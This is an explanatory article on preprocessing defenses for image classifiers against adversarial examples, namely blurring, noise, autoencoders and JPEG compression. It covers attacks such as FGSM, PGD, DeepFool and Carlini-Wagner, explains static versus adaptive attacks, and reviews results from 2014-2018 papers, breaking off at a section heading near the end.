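# Input-preprocessing defenses against adversarial examples: blurring, quantization and compression

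## Adversarial perturbations and the idea of cleaning the image first

Input-preprocessing defenses alter an image before a machine-learning system classifies it, to try to undo changes an attacker has hidden in it. They use ordinary operations such as blurring the image, rounding its pixel values, saving it as a JPEG or resizing it. Researchers proposed most of these defenses between 2014 and 2018, soon after the discovery that changes too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel a picture. The defenses stopped many attacks that were designed without considering the preprocessing, but did much worse against attackers who took it into account.

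### Classifiers, gradients and the size of a change

A digital image is a list of numbers. A color image has three for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide them by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. An image classifier is a function f that takes this list, written x, and returns one label from a fixed set. Most experiments in this field use MNIST (small grayscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small color images in ten classes) or ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

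The classifiers are neural networks. For each class, the network computes a score called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability. A loss function J(x, y) measures how badly the network does on an image x whose true class is y. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the true class. This loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss.

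An attacker changes the pixels of the image and keeps the network's weights fixed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓJ(x, y), has one entry for each pixel value, equal to the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation, the algorithm that also computes the gradients for training, computes all the entries in one backward pass through the network. From the signs of the entries, the attacker knows which pixels to brighten and which to darken to increase the loss.

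In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an image x′ = x + δ that looks like x to a person but gets a different label from the classifier. The change δ is the adversarial perturbation. In one demonstration, they altered assorted photographs so that AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, labeled every one an ostrich. This was a targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong label. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label.

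Researchers mostly measure how closely the perturbed image resembles x with one of three norms of δ. The L0 norm counts the pixels that changed. The L2 norm is the Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. If an attacker shifts 100 pixels of a gray image by 4 levels each, the L0 norm is 100, the L2 norm is 40 and the L∞ norm is 4. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that none of the three matches human perception perfectly, but they make experiments comparable.

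A test usually fixes a perturbation budget ε, the largest norm the perturbation may have. A budget of 8/255 in the L∞ norm lets the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget.

### How attackers find the perturbation

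The simplest attack came from an argument about linear models. Suppose a classifier's score is w·x, the sum of each pixel value times its weight. A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ. If no entry of δ may exceed ε in magnitude, the attacker does best by moving every pixel value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which shifts the score by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average magnitude of the weights. With 150,000 pixel values, weights of magnitude about 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the shift is about 5.9. A random pattern of +ε and −ε changes would typically shift the score by about 0.015, because its contributions mostly cancel.

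Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, applied this reasoning to neural networks, with the gradient standing in for the weights. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method requires one backward pass. At ε = 0.007, it changed the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet's label for a photograph of a panda from "panda" to "gibbon".

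A network is only roughly linear, so the best direction changes along the way. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore repeated the step with a smaller size α and computed a new gradient each time:

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₖ, y)))

The clipping function keeps each pixel value within ε of the original and within the legal range of 0 to 255. Each step changed each pixel value by one level, and the attack ran for ten steps when the budget ε was 8 levels. This attack is known as iterative FGSM, I-FGSM or the basic iterative method.

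*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made prominent a form of projected gradient descent (PGD) that uses the same update but starts from a random point inside the budget, and is often repeated from several such points. "Projection" is the step that returns the image to the allowed set. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. They therefore conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would find much better adversarial examples than PGD.

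FGSM, its iterative form and PGD all fix the budget and push the loss up. Two other attacks turn the problem round and look for the smallest change that flips the label. DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, is a piece of geometry. For a two-class linear classifier with score s(x) = w·x + b, the label flips where s(x) = 0, and the shortest way there is a straight line at right angles to that boundary:

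δ = −(s(x) / ‖w‖₂²) · w

For a neural network, DeepFool approximates the boundaries between classes as flat near the current image, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. Because this procedure tends to stop exactly on the boundary, DeepFool enlarges the final perturbation by 2 percent to push the image across. On GoogLeNet, the perturbations averaged 0.19 percent of the image's L2 norm. FGSM needed 4.7 percent at the smallest ε that fooled the network on 90 percent of images.

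The Carlini–Wagner attack, in its L2 version, searches for an image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Here Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit for class i and t is the class the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change small. The second falls as the target's logit rises relative to the largest other logit, and stops falling once the target leads by κ. The constant c sets the relative weight of the two terms, and a binary search looks for the smallest c that gives a successful attack. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) tested preprocessing with an untargeted variant, in which the second term measures the original class's lead over the class with the next-highest logit.

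At κ = 0, a larger margin of misclassification does not improve the objective, so the optimizer shrinks the perturbation until the image is barely on the wrong side of the decision boundary. The term "low-confidence adversarial examples" for such images comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). A larger κ produces high-confidence examples, which lie further past the boundary.

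DeepFool and low-confidence Carlini–Wagner images thus have almost no margin, whereas FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget even when a smaller change would be enough. Almost any disturbance can push an image with so little margin back across the decision boundary, so correcting its classification is an easy test for a defense. Carlini and Wagner saw this effect when they rounded their own adversarial examples. Their optimizer treats pixel values as continuous, but a stored image needs whole numbers, and rounding to the nearest of the 256 levels slightly degraded the examples. Where necessary, they repaired them by adjusting one pixel value at a time. Rounding rarely caused problems for FGSM at ε = 0.1.

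### Pockets or broad regions

Two early explanations of adversarial examples led to different expectations about cleaning. Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" in the space of images, so rare that ordinary test images never fall into one, yet so dense that one lies close to every image, as rational numbers do to every real number. If so, slightly disturbing the pixels should move an adversarial image out of its pocket and back among correctly classified neighbors. Goodfellow and colleagues rejected this explanation in favor of the near-linear behavior described above, under which the direction of the perturbation is what matters. Adversarial examples then fill broad, connected regions, and random noise does little because it leaves w·δ unchanged, so a preprocessor has to shrink the perturbation itself.

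Evidence soon emerged against the idea that adversarial examples lie in very thin pockets. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) works through the analogy using a classifier that gets the sign of every irrational number right and every rational number wrong. It would score perfectly on numbers drawn at random and still have errors arbitrarily close to each of them. But the analogy doesn't explain why training would produce such a strange rule. Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that one adversarial example often fools several networks with different designs, which would be odd if such images existed only at very precise locations.

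Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, made 125 adversarial images for each classifier, added random noise 100 times at each of several strengths, and recorded the labels. Moving every image out of its adversarial region took considerably stronger noise than the perturbation that had put it there, so the regions are not isolated points. The original images, however, kept their labels under noise much better than the adversarial ones did. As a defense, a disturbance of the right strength might therefore move many adversarial images out of these regions without changing the labels of most clean images.

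### Putting a preprocessor in front

In some of the first experiments with cleaning, reported in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Gu and Rigazio (2014) added noise or blur to images, hoping to move them out of the network's "blind-spots", which they at first assumed to be small and localized. In the general scheme, a preprocessor g changes the image x and the classifier f labels the result, so the defended system computes f(g(x)).

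The function g must remove the adversarial perturbation while keeping enough of the picture for f to recognize it. These requirements can conflict. A blur strong enough to turn every image flat gray removes the perturbation completely, but f can no longer recognize the picture. Guo and colleagues list both requirements and add a third, that the defense should still work when the attacker has information about it.

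The scheme had practical appeal because rounding or smoothing an image takes very little computation and leaves the network unchanged. In the main alternative, adversarial training, the developer generates adversarial examples and trains the network on them. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) describes this as at least doubling the computation needed for training. The same preprocessor can also be placed in front of any classifier (Guo and colleagues call such defenses "model-agnostic") and combined with other defenses, including adversarial training.

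### What the attacker knows

How well a preprocessor appears to work depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows both the classifier and the defense. A gray-box attacker, as Guo and colleagues use the term, knows the classifier and its weights but is unaware of the preprocessor. A black-box attacker knows neither, but can build adversarial examples on a different network and rely on them to transfer. Usage varies across papers. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a 2019 review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, defines "whitebox" by access to the model alone and lets a "blackbox" attacker observe the model's outputs.

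How the attacker uses their knowledge matters as much as the knowledge itself. In a static attack, the attacker ignores the defense and computes an adversarial image x′ against the classifier f, and the defender then passes x′ through the preprocessing step g. In an adaptive attack, the attacker targets the whole system f(g(x)).

Suppose an image has two pixels, a and b, and a classifier computes the score 3a − b and answers "cat" whenever the score is above 0.9. A clean image with both pixels at 0.5 scores 1.0, so the classifier answers "cat". An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.06 lowers a to 0.44 and raises b to 0.56. The score drops to 0.76, and the classifier no longer answers "cat". If a blur first replaces both pixels with their average, the two changes cancel. Both pixels return to 0.5 and the score returns to 1.0, so the blur completely undoes this static attack.

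An attacker who knows about the blur will lower both pixels to 0.44. Averaging leaves them unchanged, so the score is 0.88 and the system fails within the same budget. The blur still helps, because it doubles the smallest successful change per pixel from just over 0.025 to just over 0.05. But the static test would greatly overstate this gain, because the original attack moves the two pixels in opposite directions by equal amounts, and the blurred system would withstand that at any budget.

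The adaptive attack is easy to find when g is a smooth function such as a blur, because backpropagation runs through g just as it runs through the layers of the network. Gu and Rigazio noted in 2014 that new adversarial examples can be found this way after any preprocessing step. Designers of later defenses therefore looked for functions that would make the gradient less useful to attackers. Guo and colleagues wrote that g should ideally be complex, non-differentiable and perhaps random. Rounding, for instance, has a slope of zero almost everywhere, and a random resize gives a different gradient on every run. Attackers got around rounding with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which substitutes a differentiable function when computing the gradient, and around random resizing with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws.

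## First tests of blurring and denoising, 2014 to 2016

The simplest preprocessor in Gu and Rigazio's 2014 experiments was a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel value with a weighted average of the values around it. The weights follow a bell curve and add up to 1. A pixel at distance d from the center gets a weight proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²), so a larger σ gives a wider blur. In practice, software uses only the pixels inside a small square window, and the grid of weights for that window is called the kernel.

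A row of eight pixels is enough to show the effect. The row contains an edge where the brightness jumps from 100 to 160. The attacker has alternately added 4 to and subtracted 4 from the pixels. The blur weights are ¼, ½ and ¼, which approximate a narrow Gaussian.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean row | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 160 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
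| Perturbed row | 104 | 96 | 104 | 96 | 164 | 156 | 164 | 156 |
| Perturbed row after blurring | – | 100 | 100 | 115 | 145 | 160 | 160 | – |

The fourth value, for instance, is ¼·104 + ½·96 + ¼·164 = 115. The table omits the end pixels because they lack a neighbor. Blurring the clean row gives the same numbers, so the blur has removed the perturbation. The edge is still there but softer. If the attacker had switched the perturbation's sign every two pixels instead, the blur would have left changes of ±2. If the attacker had added 4 to every pixel, the blur would have removed nothing.

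A Gaussian blur is a low-pass filter, meaning it weakens high-frequency patterns, which repeat over short distances, more than low-frequency ones. With σ = 1 pixel, it keeps about 29 percent of the strength of a wave that repeats every 4 pixels and about 93 percent of one that repeats every 16. Blurring can therefore help as a defense only if the perturbation varies faster from pixel to pixel than the features the classifier needs.

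### Blur and noise on handwritten digits

Gu and Rigazio used MNIST and four small networks, one of them convolutional (built from small filters that slide across the image). They made adversarial examples by searching for a small perturbation that pushed each image toward a chosen wrong label, and tuned the search so it fooled a network on at least 99 percent of images. Then they blurred both the clean and the adversarial images and counted the errors. The table uses their names for the networks.

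| Error on | ConvNet | N100-100-10 | N200-200-10 | AE400-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, no blur | 0.9% | 1.8% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Clean images, kernel size 5 | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Clean images, kernel size 11 | 4.0% | 11.3% | 14.8% | 16.6% |
| Adversarial images, no blur | 100% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Adversarial images, kernel size 5 | 53.8% | 43.5% | 47.0% | 68.3% |
| Adversarial images, kernel size 11 | 43.8% | 62.8% | 65.5% | 78.8% |

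A kernel of size 11 cut the convolutional network's error on adversarial images from 100 to 43.8 percent but raised its error on clean images from 0.9 to 4.0 percent. The other three networks did worse on both kinds of image with the wide blur than with the narrow one. An MNIST image is only 28 pixels across, so an 11-pixel window can smear the strokes that distinguish one digit from another. Gu and Rigazio give the kernel size but not σ, so it is hard to tell exactly how strong their blur was.

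They also tried adding random Gaussian noise, averaging the network's predictions over 20 runs. With noise of standard deviation 0.1 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 1) in the input and the hidden layers, the convolutional network correctly classified more than 35 percent of the adversarial examples and lost similarly little accuracy on clean images. With either treatment, the error on adversarial images stayed far above the error on clean ones.

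Gu and Rigazio concluded that the "blind-spots" had to be larger than they had first assumed, because the perturbations withstood noise fairly well. They also concluded that the perturbation probably lay mostly in high frequencies, because blurring reduced its effect so much.

The first conclusion has held up better. Tabacof and Valle reached it independently a year later, on ImageNet as well as MNIST. Gu and Rigazio inferred the second from a drop in error rates and didn't measure the frequencies. Their attack also looked for small perturbations, so a blur may restore the right label by weakening the perturbation only somewhat, even if much of it is in frequencies that the blur lets through. Later researchers measured the frequencies directly, with mixed results.

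### A network trained to remove the perturbation

After blurring, which treats every image alike, Gu and Rigazio tried preprocessing with an autoencoder, a neural network that outputs an image of the same size as its input. Theirs passed the 784 pixel values of a digit image through layers of 256, 128 and 256 units, then reconstructed all 784. They trained it to turn adversarial images back into the originals, and also to reproduce clean images unchanged so that it would do little harm when there was no attack.

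The autoencoder worked very well against the static attack, reducing the convolutional network's error on adversarial images from 100 to 2.6 percent, with a clean error of 1.1 percent. It also worked on perturbations made for networks other than the one whose adversarial examples it was trained on. In every pairing it removed at least 90 percent of the adversarial errors, leaving 9.2 percent in the worst case. Even an autoencoder trained only to remove random noise reduced the four networks' errors to between 4.9 and 11.5 percent. Gu and Rigazio took this as a sign that adversarial perturbations have a simple structure.

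An autoencoder followed by a classifier is itself a neural network, and Gu and Rigazio attacked this combined network too. The autoencoder had looked nearly perfect against the old adversarial examples, but the new ones needed less distortion than the old ones had. On their measure, based on the squared change per pixel, the average distortion for the convolutional network fell from 0.095 without the autoencoder to 0.038 with it, and the other three networks also became easier to fool. Gu and Rigazio suggested that the autoencoder had learned to rebuild pixels without any knowledge of the classification task, and so had added blind spots of its own.

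### Backpropagating through the preprocessor

From this result they made a general objection: whatever the preprocessing, an attacker can backpropagate the error through it and find new adversarial examples. The chain rule of calculus shows how. If z = g(x) is the processed image, the gradient the attacker needs is

∇ₓJ(g(x), y) = Gᵀ ∇_z J(z, y)

where G is the matrix of derivatives of the preprocessor, with one row for each output pixel value and one column for each input pixel value. The attacker computes the classifier's gradient as usual and multiplies it by Gᵀ.

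For a Gaussian blur, away from the borders of the image, this multiplication blurs the gradient. Where the classifier's gradient flips sign from one pixel to the next, the blurred gradient is close to zero, so the attacker puts little of the perturbation into changes that the blur would erase. Patterns that vary more slowly across the image remain in the gradient and pass through the blur, so an attacker who knows about the blur automatically gets a perturbation that survives it.

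Gu and Rigazio stated the objection for any preprocessing, but they demonstrated it only for autoencoders, and the calculation needs useful derivatives, which some preprocessing, such as rounding, lacks. The objection was tested for blurring three years later, on a proposal by Li and Li (2016) in *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics*.

Li and Li built a detector for adversarial ImageNet images and replaced each pixel in the images it flagged with the average of the 3×3 block around it. Top-5 accuracy, the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-ranked guesses, rose from almost 0 to 73.0 percent, compared with 86.5 percent on the original images. A 5×5 average reached 68.0 percent. Li and Li called the experiment overly simplistic. They mainly wanted to show that networks rely too much on very local detail, since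 a person would hardly notice changes inside a 3×3 block.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner attacked the bare classifier and then applied the 3×3 average, which corrected 80 percent of their low-confidence adversarial examples. An attack that didn't account for the blur needed about three times as much distortion to survive it. They then attacked the classifier and blur together. Because a 3×3 average is equivalent to an extra convolutional layer with fixed weights, their usual attack worked without modification, and the average distance to an adversarial example was no greater than without the blur.

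Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, proposed a possible defense against an attacker who knows the preprocessing, which is to change it after the attack. Their preprocessing, called "foveation", crops a region around the object, and the network sees only that region. ImageNet networks learn to recognize objects at many positions and sizes, but the effect of a perturbation depends much more on exactly where it falls, so cropping and rescaling should disrupt the perturbation more than the object. On three ImageNet networks, accuracy on adversarial images after cropping came close to accuracy on clean images. When Luo and colleagues computed the perturbation for one crop, switching to a different crop still mostly restored accuracy. This attacker prepared for only one crop, though, not the whole range the defender might choose from.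 Expectation over transformation later made that stronger kind of attack practical.

### Destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues came to the subject from the attacker's side. They wanted to know whether adversarial examples would still work if a system saw them through a camera, and for this they needed a way to measure how well a perturbation survives a change to the image. Their measure, the destruction rate, applies to any transformation T:

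d = (images classified correctly when clean, wrongly when perturbed, and correctly again after T) / (images classified correctly when clean and wrongly when perturbed)

Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack fools it on 500 of those. If blurring restores the correct label for 200 of the 500, the destruction rate is 40 percent. A high rate is good for the defender, but it doesn't account for any harm the transformation does to clean images, so it is of little use for judging a defense unless clean accuracy is reported too.

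Kurakin and colleagues measured how often image transformations destroy adversarial examples, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the Inception v3 classifier and perturbations of at most 16 levels out of 255. They compared FGSM, its iterative form, and a targeted iterative attack that aims for the class the network considers least likely. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5 percent of the adversarial examples from the first two attacks and fewer than 20 percent from the third. This is roughly as expected, because changing the contrast scales the picture and the perturbation by the same factor. Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression (which other researchers were testing as a defense that year) destroyed many more, up to 80 or 90 percent for the iterative attacks, though none destroyed every adversarial example.

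### Printed and photographed images

For the camera test, they printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a hand-held phone under ordinary indoor lighting. They used QR codes in the page corners to crop and straighten the pictures automatically. Each setting used 102 images, either chosen at random or preselected so that the network classified the clean version correctly and the adversarial version wrongly, each with at least 80 percent confidence. The table gives the results for a budget of 16 levels, counting only the network's top prediction.

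| Attack | Accuracy before printing, random images | Accuracy on photos, random images | Destruction rate, random images | Destruction rate, preselected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Iterative FGSM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the printed images reversed the attacks' order of effectiveness. The least-likely-class attack, almost perfect on the digital files, became the weakest of the three, while FGSM remained almost as effective as before. (Accuracy on photos of clean images was between 71 and 80 percent.) Smaller perturbations survived less often. With a budget of 2 pixel levels, 61.1 percent of the FGSM examples and 82.1 percent of the least-likely-class examples no longer fooled the classifier after being photographed.

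Kurakin and colleagues' explanation is that iterative attacks make subtler changes. Unlike FGSM, which takes one crude step, an iterative attack doesn't always use the whole perturbation budget, and its final pixel changes depend closely on one another. Printing and photographing disturb those fine relationships. The results for the preselected images fit this account. Under the iterative attacks, images that fooled the network with high confidence were, surprisingly, easier to repair, apparently because that confidence depended on especially delicate combinations of changes. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment didn't separate it from the effect of FGSM's perturbations being larger overall.

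Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, ran similar tests and reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that adversarial examples are no real threat to systems that read text. They imitated a scanner by shifting, blurring, cropping and adding noise to adversarial MNIST digits. A slight blur restored 58.6 percent of the FGSM examples, noise restored 28.4 percent, and cropping one pixel and resizing restored 78.3 percent. Turning every pixel black or white restored 99.2 percent.

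That conclusion depends heavily on which adversarial examples Graese and colleagues used. They made the FGSM examples by raising ε only until the label flipped, which leaves the images barely over the decision boundary. The perturbations were also not designed to survive scanning. They acknowledge that their argument doesn't cover an attacker who can submit a digital file directly, as someone trying to get past an online image filter would.

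*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) continued the dispute using the same measure, the destruction rate, for printed images photographed from different distances and angles. It reported that changing the distance severely disrupted most attacks. Kurakin and colleagues had already warned against reading such figures as a limit on what attackers can do. They described their own success rates as a lower bound because their attacks made no allowance for the camera. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018) supports that caution. It found that adversarial examples built to withstand Gaussian noise also had much lower destruction rates under rotation, blurring and JPEG compression, although they were not designed to withstand those three.

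## JPEG compression as a defense, and attacks that include it

Kurakin and colleagues treated JPEG compression as one of several disturbances, but other researchers soon proposed it as a defense. Almost every computer already has software that reads and writes JPEG files, and compressing an image takes a few milliseconds. JPEG also seemed suited to removing adversarial perturbations because it was designed to discard detail that people hardly notice, and these perturbations are similarly hard to see. However, it discards only some of the changes that people miss, and the arithmetic of the format determines which ones.

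### From pixels to rounded frequencies

CCITT (1992), at that time the international standards body for telephone and telegraph systems, published the JPEG standard as Recommendation T.81. The encoder usually begins by rewriting each pixel's red, green and blue values as one brightness value, Y, and two color values, Cb and Cr:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B
Cb = 128 − 0.169R − 0.331G + 0.5B
Cr = 128 + 0.5R − 0.419G − 0.081B

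People see fine detail in brightness better than in color, so most encoders then halve the width and height of the two color channels, which is called chroma subsampling. Each remaining color value is typically the average over a 2×2 square of pixels. This step alone removes some perturbations. Suppose an attacker adds 10 to the blue value of two pixels in each square and subtracts 10 from the other two. The changes of ±5 in Cb cancel, as do the smaller changes in Cr, leaving only a change of about ±1.1 in brightness.

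Next, the encoder cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 values, subtracts 128 from every value and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT). The DCT rewrites the 64 values s(x, y) of a block as 64 coefficients S(u, v), each of which measures how strongly one wave pattern is present:

S(u, v) = ¼ · C(u) · C(v) · Σₓ Σᵧ s(x, y) · cos((2x+1)uπ/16) · cos((2y+1)vπ/16)

Here x, y, u and v run from 0 to 7, C(0) is 1/√2 and every other C is 1. S(0, 0) is eight times the block's average value. The waves oscillate faster as u and v grow, and S(7, 7) is the coefficient of a pattern that flips sign at every pixel, like a checkerboard. The inverse DCT recovers the block exactly, and the squares of the 64 coefficients have the same sum as the squares of the 64 values.

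The loss comes in the next step, quantization. The encoder divides each coefficient by the matching entry Q(u, v) of a quantization table and rounds to the nearest whole number. The decoder later multiplies by the same entry, so every coefficient ends up as a multiple of the step size Q(u, v). In CCITT's example table for brightness, the entries range from 10 among the slow waves to 121 among the fast ones. The table for color is coarser still, with 99 in most positions.

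The "quality" setting in JPEG software scales these tables. *Deep Image Codec Control for Vision Models* (Reich, 2023) gives the usual formula. For a quality q of 50 or more, the scale is 200 − 2q percent, and below 50 it is 5000/q percent. The software then rounds the scaled entries to whole numbers and keeps them between 1 and 255. Quality 50 leaves the tables as they are, quality 75 halves the entries and quality 25 doubles them. According to the JPEG standard, halving the entries usually makes the decoded picture nearly indistinguishable from the original.

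After quantization, the encoder packs the whole numbers into a file without further loss. The decoder unpacks them, multiplies by the table entries, inverts the DCT, enlarges the color channels and converts the result back to red, green and blue.

### What rounding does to a perturbation

Suppose an attacker raises the brightness of some pixels in a block by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, and the defender compresses the image at quality 75. The squares of the 64 changes add up to 64, so if the pattern is irregular enough to spread evenly over the coefficients, each coefficient changes by about 1. The smallest step in the brightness table at this quality is 5, so a change of 1 is always less than half a step. Whether rounding removes the change depends on how close the clean coefficient was to a rounding boundary.

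| Clean coefficient | Change | Step size | Clean coefficient after JPEG | Perturbed coefficient after JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 41 | +1 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 9.5 | +1 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | +10 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | +10 | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | +10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

If a clean coefficient is close to a multiple of the quantization step, rounding returns it to that multiple and removes the change. But with a step of 20, a coefficient of 9.5 rounds to 0, and adding 1 makes it round to 20, so a change of 1 becomes a change of 20. If clean coefficients were spread evenly between the multiples, one in twenty would jump like this, and the average change would still be 1. JPEG can remove a perturbation because the coefficients of photographs are spread unevenly, with most of the high-frequency ones close to zero, which is a multiple of every step.

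A perturbation of ±10 spread in the same way changes each coefficient by about 10. JPEG at quality 75 has 64 brightness steps, and 23 of them, all for slower waves, are smaller than 20. There, a change of 10 is enough to move a coefficient from one multiple of the step to another.

The arrangement of the changes matters as much as their size. A checkerboard of ±1 changes has its largest effect on S(7, 7), which changes by about 6.6. The quantization step there is 50, so rounding removes the checkerboard from any block whose clean coefficients are near multiples of their quantization steps. Brightening the left half of the block by 1 and darkening the right half by 1 changes the coefficient of the slowest horizontal wave by about 7.2. The step there is 6, so the change survives. The two perturbations are equally large in all three norms, and a person would hardly notice either.

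### The "JPG subspace"

Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016), in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, gave a geometric reason to expect JPEG to help. Natural photographs make up a tiny part of all possible pixel grids. Networks are trained to perform well only on that part, so adversarial examples probably lie outside it. Nobody knows how to move an arbitrary image back onto the set of natural photographs. But datasets such as ImageNet consist of JPEG files, so their photographs also belong to a larger set, which they called the "JPG subspace", and compressing an image moves it onto this set. If adversarial perturbations point roughly straight out of the set, compression should remove them.

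They tested the idea on the ImageNet validation images with OverFeat, which has five convolutional layers and three others. They scaled and cropped each image to 221×221 pixels, perturbed it with FGSM by 1, 5 or 10 levels out of 255, and compressed it at quality 75. They recorded accuracy and the average probability the network assigned to its predicted label for the clean image.

| Images | Accuracy | Accuracy after JPEG | Probability of original label | Probability after JPEG |
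|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58% | – | 0.61 | – |
| Perturbed by 1 level | 23% | 48% | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Perturbed by 5 levels | 11% | 26% | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Perturbed by 10 levels | 9% | 17% | 0.04 | 0.04 |

For the smallest perturbation, JPEG restored 25 of the 35 percentage points lost to the attack. In one example, the attack made the network label a photograph of an agama, a kind of lizard, as "rock crab" with a probability of 0.93. After compression, the network labeled it "agama" again, with a probability of 0.96. For the largest perturbation, JPEG restored only 8 of 49 points. Dziugaite and colleagues called the method "far from a solution", since even the largest perturbations were barely visible to an untrained eye.

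They also tested whether any disturbance of the same size would work as well as JPEG compression. For each adversarial image, they took the changes that JPEG had made to the pixel values, shuffled them at random and added this "JPG noise" to the image. With the 1-level perturbation, the noise lowered accuracy on the adversarial images from 23 percent to 7 percent.

The control rules out the simplest explanation, that the adversarial image is so unstable that any change of this strength would restore the label. JPEG's changes have to fall in particular places to help. But the control doesn't separate the effect of removing the perturbation from the damage that noise does to any image. Shuffling turns compression errors that follow the picture into random speckle, and the published results don't cover clean images with the same speckle.

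The "JPG subspace" has weaker support. Scaling and cropping the images before the attack moved their pixels out of line with the 8×8 blocks of the original files, so even the clean images were no longer strictly in the subspace. Compressing clean images slightly lowered the average probability of their labels. Dziugaite and colleagues wrote that they didn't yet understand why JPEG reversed small perturbations, and suggested computing the DCT of adversarial images to find out. Rounding explains much of the pattern without any special geometry, since a change of 1 level is often within half a quantization step and a change of 10 often isn't.

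### Retraining on compressed images

Quality 75 is a mild setting. Stronger compression removes more of the perturbation, but it adds distortions that the classifier was not trained on, such as visible edges between blocks. Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017), in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, measured this trade-off on CIFAR-10 and on a 43-class set of German traffic signs. As they lowered the quality, the success rates of FGSM and DeepFool first fell and then rose.

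On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's success rate dropped most steeply between no compression and quality 100. At quality 100 every quantization step size is 1, so rounding the frequencies changes almost nothing, but the encoder still downsamples the color channels. Das and colleagues suggested that DeepFool changes color more than brightness. They also noted that its minimal perturbations are easy to remove, which alone may explain the drop.

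To reduce the accuracy lost to strong compression, they retrained the network on compressed images, which they called "vaccinating" it. They trained nine networks, one for each quality from 100 down to 20 in steps of 10, starting each from the weights of the one before. The network trained at quality 20 did best on images of quality 20 and worst on images of quality 100. The full defense compresses each image at all nine qualities, runs all nine networks on every version, and chooses the label with the most of the 81 votes.

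| Test images | Original network | 81-vote ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 82.9% | 83.2% |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM (ε = 0.02) | 29.0% | 79.6% |
| CIFAR-10, DeepFool | 27.4% | 82.7% |
| Traffic signs, clean | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| Traffic signs, FGSM (ε = 0.08) | 41.0% | 73.4% |
| Traffic signs, DeepFool | 68.2% | 91.7% |

Unlike most preprocessing, the ensemble did not reduce accuracy on clean images, and it corrected nearly all the DeepFool images on CIFAR-10. But Das and colleagues generated every adversarial image in this comparison using the original network, which is not part of the ensemble. The figures therefore measure how well the attack transfers to nine other networks that receive compressed copies of the images.

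They did consider an attacker who retrains and attacks the vaccinated networks, and they tested attacks on each network separately. Each attack had little effect on most of the other networks, so they argued that an attack can distort an image for only one network's range of JPEG qualities at a time. They didn't test an attack on several networks at once. They wrote that the defender could switch to another combination of qualities if an attacker learned which ones the ensemble uses. They later developed the approach into a defense named SHIELD.

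### A version of JPEG with useful gradients

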